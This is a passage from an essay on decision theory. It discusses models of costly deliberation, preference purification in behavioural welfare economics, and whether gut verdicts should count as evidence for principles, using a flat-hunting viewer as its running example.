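The menu is worth 8, so she is indifferent between it and the sure 8. Independence requires her to remain indifferent when each is mixed with an even chance of a sure 8. The sure option mixed with itself is still worth 8. But if she has to choose from the menu before the toss, the mixture with the menu is worth only 7, because her thinking is wasted if the coin gives her the sure 8. A sensible calculation therefore leads her to violate independence.

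The violation disappears if she can choose after the toss, because she then thinks only if she gets the menu. Ergin and Sarver give the example of a coin that sends someone to a seafood restaurant or a steakhouse. She may prefer to see the coin land before deciding what to eat, rather than plan a meal for each restaurant. They call this aversion to contingent planning. It can arise even when thinking takes no effort, if she has time to think about the fish or the steaks but not both.

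This result concerns menus from which the viewer still has to choose, so it doesn't show that Independence fails for all first preferences. If each menu contains only one option, there is nothing to think about, and the model ranks lotteries by their expected utility. It therefore gives no defence of Allais's choices unless the person must make a decision before the lottery is settled. Ergin and Sarver mention an example from Jan Mossin, in which a person must decide how much to save before she learns her income.

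Ergin and Sarver replace Independence and keep five axioms:

1. The ranking of menus is complete and transitive.
2. It is continuous, in a strong sense that prevents small changes to a menu from having disproportionate effects.
3. If one menu is at least as good as another, it is also at least as good as having to plan choices from both before a lottery selects one.
4. When a fixed chance of a sure outcome is mixed into two menus, replacing that outcome in both with another sure outcome doesn't change which menu she prefers.
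5. Adding options never makes a menu worse.

The fourth axiom reflects that her incentive to think depends on how likely her choice is to count, not on what she gets if it doesn't. In the example, thinking raises the value of her choice by 5 but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2, so she gains from thinking only if her choice has more than a 40% chance of counting. Below that, she does better to follow whatever initial leaning she has. The model therefore explains why the same person acts on first preferences in some situations and considered ones in others.

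It also links the two kinds of preference. Before thinking, her value for each flat is the average of the values she might have afterwards. At the door each flat is worth 5 to her, because it is equally likely to turn out to be worth 10 or nothing. If she had a 70% chance of finding that B was the valuable one, B would be worth 7 and A worth 3, and she would lean towards B. Her first lean is thus an unbiased forecast of what she will find. If she knew that an hour's thought usually lowers her opinion of large, noisy flats, she would already have a lower opinion of them.

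That condition fits Plott's discovery view better than the construction view. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak found that people's ratings shift to support whichever option they are coming to favour. If so, probably only an unusually self-aware person would discount her enthusiasm in advance.

A person's choices between menus reveal which ways of thinking are useful to her and how much effort they take relative to the stakes. But they can't separate how likely a change of mind is from how strong it would be. For example, a one-in-three chance that she will come to care intensely about quiet can produce the same choices as a two-in-three chance that she will care half as much.

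There is evidence that people will give up control of a decision to avoid having to consider it. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) offered people a menu of investments and let them hand the choice to someone else. People, even experienced decision-makers, were more willing to do so when they would otherwise have had to consider the options. The result supports the idea that people want to avoid the effort of thinking, but not the more specific claim that they correctly weigh that effort against its benefits.

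The fifth axiom has clearer exceptions. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, gave people a tedious task and asked whether they wanted the option of reading a story during it. Some preferred not to have the option. Temptation can therefore make a longer menu worse, and so could regret about the flats a person turned down.

### Deciding how long to think

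The viewer in the example knows that thinking would lose her 2 and could gain her 5, but it is unclear how she could know this before thinking. If choosing well takes effort, then choosing how much effort to spend presumably does too, and so does deciding how to make that choice.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, describes a choice between an option that pays $100 and one that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. Someone offered this choice could test the number on a computer, but she might not know how long that would take. She could look for a better method in a book on algorithms, but then she would have to decide whether the book was worth buying. A model that assumes she picks the best method therefore seems to assume the unlimited reasoning ability it was meant to avoid assuming.

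Lipman's answer is to keep enlarging the set of options. The viewer's set starts with the flats. The first round adds every way of getting clearer about them, such as a second visit or an hour's thought. She may be unsure how useful those methods are, so the next round adds every way of getting clearer about the methods, such as asking a friend whether second visits help. Infinitely many rounds may not be enough, but Lipman continues beyond them and proves that the process eventually reaches a set that already contains every way of refining her view of the options in it. She then picks the option in that set that seems best to her.

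Only the modeller has to work through the infinite sequence, to describe everything the viewer could do and how it looks to her. Lipman assumes that people always choose what they perceive to be best, so any limit on their rationality comes from what they perceive.

Lipman's agent starts with what he calls a "primitive, gut-level view", and she acts on it if she has to choose without computing anything. He remarks that the structure of this view is not obvious, and he describes it with a set of states and a utility function to simplify the exposition. But he notes that his main result needs almost none of that structure. We can therefore model the decision to stop thinking without first settling which axioms gut preferences satisfy.

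This shows that a model of costly thinking can be consistent despite the regress, but the viewer can't use it to decide when to stop thinking. Lipman allows her perceptions to be completely inaccurate, so if she wrongly believes that an hour's thought would be useless and signs at once, she has still chosen what seemed best. Without independent evidence about what she perceives, almost any choice would fit the model.

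Ergin and Sarver avoid the regress differently. They start from a person's ranking of menus and prove that, if it obeys their axioms, she acts *as if* she had chosen the best amount of thinking. They don't claim that she does this calculation, so it doesn't matter whether she could. We also can't tell from her ranking whether she optimises only over ways of thinking about flats or also over ways of choosing among those ways of thinking, because both would lead to the same ranking.

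That reply is sound as long as she obeys the axioms, but the first axiom requires a complete ranking of menus. Suppose an agent offers to hold both flats for a day for £50. In this model, she needs a precise enough idea of how much a day's thought would help her to accept or refuse. Someone at the door may have no such idea, so the model, though built to explain limited thinking, still assumes completeness at the stage where that assumption is least plausible.

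### What data could separate the models

Any of these accounts could explain why a viewer switches from B to A. The reminder may have emphasized quiet, she may have realized on reflection that she never wanted a large flat, or she may have learned that the developer is unlikely to build. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the circumstances as well as record the switch.

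Researchers could randomly remind some viewers about quiet and others about space. Ertemel's model allows only switches towards quieter flats in the first group and towards roomier flats in the second. Ergin and Sarver's model allows switches in both directions, but it implies that thinking shouldn't change the average value people place on a flat. If reminders about quiet reliably reduced what viewers would pay for B, that would count against the averaging condition, provided the reminders told them nothing new. Researchers would also have to repeat each question to allow for slips.

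The timing of the coin toss gives a sharper test of whether thinking takes effort. In the worked example, the viewer should be willing to give up to 1 to see the coin before she chooses, because waiting raises the gamble's value from 7 to 8. Someone who finds thinking effortless and has enough time for it should not be willing to give up anything.

Changing the stakes would help to measure the cost of thinking. Diasakos (2009), in *Complexity and Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Problems*, infers the cost of looking further ahead from the gains that people forgo by not doing so, and predicts that larger gains will make them look further. If the better flat were worth 3 instead of 10, and the other still worth nothing, thinking would gain the viewer 1.5 instead of 5. If she thinks when the better flat is worth 10 but not when it is worth 3, her cost lies between 1.5 and 5, and intermediate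 stakes would narrow the range. Neither Ertemel's model nor that of Gilboa and colleagues predicts that raising all the stakes in proportion will make her change her mind more often.

Researchers could usefully test the model of Gilboa and colleagues by changing the evidence without changing the viewer's tastes. If a planning notice narrowed the chance of building from 20–50% to 20–30%, A's lowest expected score would rise from 4.5 to 5.1, and a cautious viewer would switch from B to A. Researchers could also ask her which preferences she thinks she could justify to someone else. If she kept choosing A over B while agreeing that she could justify only a preference for B over A, she would violate Consistency.

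Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2022) designed experiments that bear on whether people know how much thinking is worth. They offered people tools that make it easier to pay attention, such as help with planning when to finish online course modules, and varied the reward for finishing. If people judge the value of attention correctly, their demand for the tools should change with the reward in a specific way derived from theory. A similar experiment on choosing a flat could vary the price of a checklist or of an extra day to decide.

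Asking the viewer what she would pay to keep both flats open makes her think about both, so it would be safer to ask one randomly chosen group for menu values and another for first choices. The results would then describe the groups better than they describe any one viewer.

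## Which preferences should count when the two disagree?

The viewer favoured flat B at the door and favours flat A an hour later. Even if researchers could measure both rankings perfectly, a friend choosing for her, or a council deciding what kind of flat to build for people like her, would still have to decide which ranking to use.

A person's considered preference is the obvious choice, but it may also contain mistakes, and often nobody knows what it is. Many behavioural economists therefore use preference purification, which means inferring the consistent preferences a person would have if she made no errors, and measuring her welfare by them.

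### Correcting mistakes on someone's behalf

Purification is most convincing where the mistake is obvious. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, mention energy markets in which competing suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Hardly anyone would conclude that these customers want to pay more, so a welfare measure that treated their choices as their preferences would be wrong.

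Purification is also meant to help people without imposing anyone else's values on them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the "nudge", a change in how options are presented that steers people without removing any option. They want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves", and they regard a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

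Sometimes the person cannot be asked again. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict each other. They propose estimating from those answers how much the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses, correcting for both, and choosing the treatment with the highest expected utility.

Other inconsistencies are harder to correct. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked other students to choose between a mug and the same sums of money. Everyone could go home with either a mug or cash, yet the median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. It seems irrational to value a mug more than twice as highly because of how someone phrased the offer, but that doesn't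 tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

### Is there a consistent person inside?

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes such questions have answers. In their view, it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences.

They test this view with a story about Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. If Joe's values make fruit the better choice, SuperReasoner will work that out and take the fruit. But Joe's values may not determine which is better. SuperReasoner then has no ranking of the two, still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent, and makes no error of reasoning by taking it. If rationality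 required him to have a ranking, he would have to make one up, and it would be hard to argue that Joe had held it all along.

The same goes for the flat viewer. With unlimited reasoning she would never get the five-year sum wrong, but it wouldn't give her a weight on space if she didn't already have one.

Infante and colleagues doubt that the rational agent can be found in System 2, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. They argue that System 2 evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and seems mainly to support it, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce complete and consistent preferences by itself.

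Defenders of purification can answer that they never needed a hidden agent. Beck's *The econ within or the econ above* (2023) bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how she reasons. On this account, purified preferences are the ones she ought to have, given what she cares about, even if nobody has worked them out, just as a restaurant bill has a correct total even if none of the diners has added it up. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticised Hausman's defence of purification in *On the Econ within*, but they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

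This is a good answer to the accusation of bad psychology, but it works only if there is just one set of preferences that the person ought to have, as there is just one correct total for a bill.

### The precision fallacy

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that there may be several. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rationality requires a person to have complete, transitive and stable preferences.
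2. This requirement does not single out any particular preferences.
3. The person's present desires may not single out any either.
4. Her welfare, in the sense that these economists want to measure, depends on her own attitudes.
5. So until she adopts precise preferences, there may be no fact about which option is better for her.

Thoma grants the first premise for the sake of argument. The premise is doubtful for someone who is still deliberating, but dropping it would only weaken the case for purification. The fallacy is to infer from it that the person's welfare can be measured precisely. Parents have a duty to register a name for their baby, but it doesn't follow that the baby already has a correct name for them to discover.

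Thoma gives an example of three flats, which we can call Small, Medium and Large.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Medium | Close |
| Medium | Medium | Short | Far |
| Large | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Someone who counts advantages prefers Medium to Small for its size and commute, Large to Medium for its size and closeness to nature, and Small to Large for its commute and closeness to nature. Transitivity requires her to give up at least one of these preferences, but not any particular one.

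Whether her desires can settle the question depends on how much weight each feature gets. If each flat gets 1, 2 or 3 points for each feature, with 3 for the best, and the features have equal weight, all three flats tie with an average of 2. Slightly unequal weights break the tie, but different weights favour different flats.

| Weights on size, commute, nature | Small | Medium | Large | Ranking |
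|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | Large, Medium, Small |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | Medium, Small, Large |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Small, Large, Medium |

Each ranking keeps two of her original preferences and reverses the third, and each puts a different flat first. If what she cares about is consistent with all three sets of weights, an economist has no basis for claiming that Large is really best for her.

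The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which is true of only some people. Suppose she would pay an extra $200 a month to have Large instead of Medium, and the same to have Medium instead of Small, but only $5 to have Small instead of Large. Her attitudes then give her a good reason to drop the last preference, so the purifier knows which one to remove. Thoma accepts that some violations of the axioms are plain mistakes of this kind, but argues that many are not, because people's desires are vague, or they have no fixed way to trade one desire off against another, or they have no settled attitude to risk. Savage, for instance, made his answers to Allais consistent by changing one of them, but he could have changed the other instead.

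A purifier might treat such a person as indifferent between Small and Medium. Thoma replies that this is still too precise, because the person's attitudes may fail the small-improvement test. An indifferent person would come to prefer Medium if it were one square metre larger, but this person might not.

Adopting precise preferences may not make her welfare precise either. If she comes to care more about nature than size, there is now a fact about which flat suits her. But she may simply pick a ranking and stick to it to avoid paying fees for changing her mind. Thoma suggests that her desires are then as vague as before and her welfare may still be indeterminate. A viewer who signs a lease at five to twelve because time has run out is probably in this position.

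This matters in practice because purifiers may correct people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who switches between A and B without losing anything isn't acting against her own interests, but an adviser with an overly precise model might push her towards one of them. Whoever makes the model precise can also build their own values into it. According to Thoma, writers on nudging tend to assume that shoppers really want the healthier snack, and methods like the one for the unconscious patient push people towards neutrality about risk. The doctor still has to choose a treatment and may have good reasons for choosing that way, but they aren't the patient's reasons if the patient's attitudes don't settle the matter.

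### Counting only the choices that never conflict

Thoma sees two ways forward and regards the choice between them as partly moral and political. Economists can keep a precise measure by openly drawing on values other than the person's own, but then they no longer measure her welfare purely by her own standards. Or they can use a measure that leaves some pairs of options unranked. Thoma's main example is from Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), which counts X as better than Y for a person if she never chooses Y when X is available. This must hold for every list that contains both options and every way of presenting them, except in situations the analyst has a reason to exclude.

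Suppose a student would value the mug at $7.12 if she already had it and at $3.12 if she were choosing between it and money. She prefers the mug to $2 in both cases, so the mug is better for her than $2. Similarly, $10 is better for her than the mug. At $5, she would keep a mug she already had but take the money if she were choosing, so the method doesn't rank the mug against $5. The analyst can make the first two welfare judgements without deciding which valuation was mistaken.

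The relation can't form a cycle if she would choose something from every finite list. Suppose Large were better than Medium, Medium better than Small, and Small better than Large. If she were offered all three, she couldn't choose any of them, because each has a better alternative on the list. But she would have to choose something, so there can be no such cycle.

In Thoma's example, suppose the person always takes Large when she sees all three flats. She never picks Medium when Large is available, or Small when Medium is available, so Large is better than Medium and Medium is better than Small. Large and Small are unranked, because she picks Small from the pair and Large from the full list. The relation therefore isn't transitive, but Large is still the only flat on the full list with no better alternative. An analyst who saw only her choices between pairs would have found a cycle.

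The relation also never overrules a choice. If she ever picks Y from a list that contains X, it does not rank X above Y. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs. If another relation ranked X above Y when theirs didn't, she must at some point have chosen Y with X available, so that relation would overrule her choice.

When a person chooses consistently in each frame of mind and every list can come up in every frame, the relation holds only when all her frames agree. It then works much like a set of utility functions, one for each frame of mind.

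This caution means that a single contrary choice removes a ranking. If the person in Thoma's example sometimes picks Small from the full list, sometimes Medium and sometimes Large, all three flats are unranked. Slips also remove rankings. If the viewer truly prefers A+ to A but ticks the wrong box 5% of the time, the chance that she never does so is about 36% over 20 choices and less than 1% over 100, so the relation loses rankings as the analyst collects more data. Bernheim and Rangel accept that it can be extremely coarse when conflicts are severe. They also prove that it comes close to the standard measure when every choice a person makes is close to the best one available, but this may not cover slips, since even a rare one can be far from the best. First preferences are often noisy, so an analyst would have to filter out the slips before applying the relation to them.

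### Deciding which choices to leave out

Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to exclude choices made by someone who misunderstood her options. Their example is American pedestrians in Britain, who step into the road after looking only to the left, but not because they are indifferent to being hit by a car.

This partly answers whether the viewer's first or considered preference should count. If she favoured B at the door because she hadn't noticed the busy road outside, we can disregard that preference. If she had noticed everything and later came to care more about quiet, we shouldn't exclude her first choice just because she made it quickly. Both choices then count, and the method ranks neither flat above the other.

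Asking her which of her two preferences should count doesn't settle the question, because her answer would be another choice, made at a particular time and in a particular mood. Bernheim and Rangel note that giving that answer special authority would need its own justification, and that asking her to choose between her choices again leads to a regress. Defining welfare as what she would want after calm reflection doesn't avoid the problem. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that this definition already reflects a preference about which preferences should count, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

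Recent experiments show how hard it is to tell which choices to exclude. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's objectives and perfect powers of calculation would choose differently. They compared three ways of detecting such choices, using more than 74,000 decisions by over 4,000 people:

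- checking whether people understood the facts of the problem
- asking how confident they were in their decision
- checking whether the same pattern of choice appears in similar tasks that involve no risk, where it is clearly an error.

They applied these methods to two common patterns: reluctance to take small risks, and the common ratio effect, in which people prefer the safer lottery when its prize is certain but switch to the riskier one when both prizes become unlikely, as many do with Allais's lotteries. The methods gave different results. Tests of understanding indicated that neither pattern was due to error, but the comparison with riskless tasks indicated that both were. Confidence ratings implied that the people who *didn't* show the patterns were making choices that could be improved.

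None of the methods is reliable enough to settle the dispute. Tests of understanding missed a substantial share of the objective errors in the riskless tasks. People often reported low confidence because the lottery might turn out badly, they were close to indifferent, or they weren't sure what they valued. Many of the apparent errors in riskless tasks came from people who thought the tasks involved risk, and both patterns were much weaker among people who understood that there was no risk.

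The result for confidence calls for particular caution with first preferences, because a viewer who says "B, but I'm not sure" may have overlooked something or may simply have no firm view about how much quiet is worth. Excluding her choice makes sense if she overlooked something, but if she has no firm view, it would discard good evidence that her preferences are indeterminate. Bernheim and colleagues also doubt that any evidence could show that someone should have had different standards if she understood her options and chose the best one by her own. If they are right, testing can show that a first preference rested on a missed fact, but not that it gave space too much weight.

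### Should gut verdicts count as evidence for principles?

Gut reactions also influence which principles people accept. The two common reactions to Allais's lotteries together violate Independence, so a person has to reject either Independence or one of the reactions.

A popular way to handle such conflicts is reflective equilibrium. A person compares her verdicts about cases with the principles she finds plausible, and revises whichever she has less reason to keep, until they fit together. Infante and colleagues quote similar advice from Savage, who said that anyone who tentatively accepts a theory should study the cases where it seems to lead her astray. She must then decide on reflection whether to keep her first impression or accept what the theory implies.

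There is a good case for counting verdicts about particular cases. The rule "choose whichever flat is better on more features" sounds sensible, but it can favour a flat beside a motorway because it has one more square metre and a slightly larger window. Without a verdict about that flat, we might never notice what is wrong with the rule. Besides, most people accept principles like transitivity because they seem right, and it is hard to see why that impression should count when an impression about a particular case doesn't.

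The main objection is that a verdict is not a reason in its own right. Saying that the viewer should take B means that her reasons favour B, so any support the verdict gives comes from those reasons, and counting it as well would count them twice. Suppose she feels strongly that she should take B, infers that she must put more than half the weight on space, and then cites that weight as her reason for taking B. This reasoning is circular, and she should have asked directly how much space matters to her.

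The same thing can happen with principles. Suppose a stranger offers, in exchange for $5, a tiny chance of an astronomically large benefit to humanity. Most people feel that they shouldn't pay. A theory can fit this verdict by putting an upper limit on how good any outcome can be. One objection is that whether saving a billion lives is a billion times better than saving one depends on the value of those lives, and the wish to keep $5 is no evidence about that. The verdict can still be useful, because it prompts people to look for a reason they had missed.

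One reply is that people often can't put their reasons into words. An experienced renter may feel uneasy about a flat and discover only months later that damp was the cause. Her unease was good evidence because she had lived in many flats and found out what was wrong with them. A critic of verdicts can accept this and ask for a similar track record in decision theory. Nobody has one for cases in which strangers make astronomical offers, because no one ever finds out whether they chose correctly.

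A second reply is that a conclusion can be evidence about the reasoning behind it. If a diner guesses that her bill will be $50 and then adds it up to $90, she should check the addition, even though her guess has no effect on the menu prices. Similarly, a strong verdict against a principle is a good reason to recheck the argument for it. But if the diner checks carefully and still gets $90, she should give her guess very little weight. Verdicts on unfamiliar cases also seem to deserve very little weight if the argument against them holds up when carefully rechecked.

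Critics of verdicts say that impressions about principles are different because people don't take them to rest on further reasons. That seems right for "if one option is certain to turn out better than another, prefer it". It is less clear for Independence, which many people accept only after reading an argument for it. The objection also threatens some standard arguments for the axioms. A money pump shows that a pattern of choices has a bad result, but not what is wrong with any particular preference in it.

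For Allais's lotteries, then, the reason behind a reaction matters more than its strength. A player who sees how the two choices are related and still wants the sure $24,000 can say that she values certainty. Other people can then consider whether certainty is worth what she gives up for it, and reject Independence if they decide that it is. The same answers from a player who hasn't noticed the connection are no evidence against the axiom.
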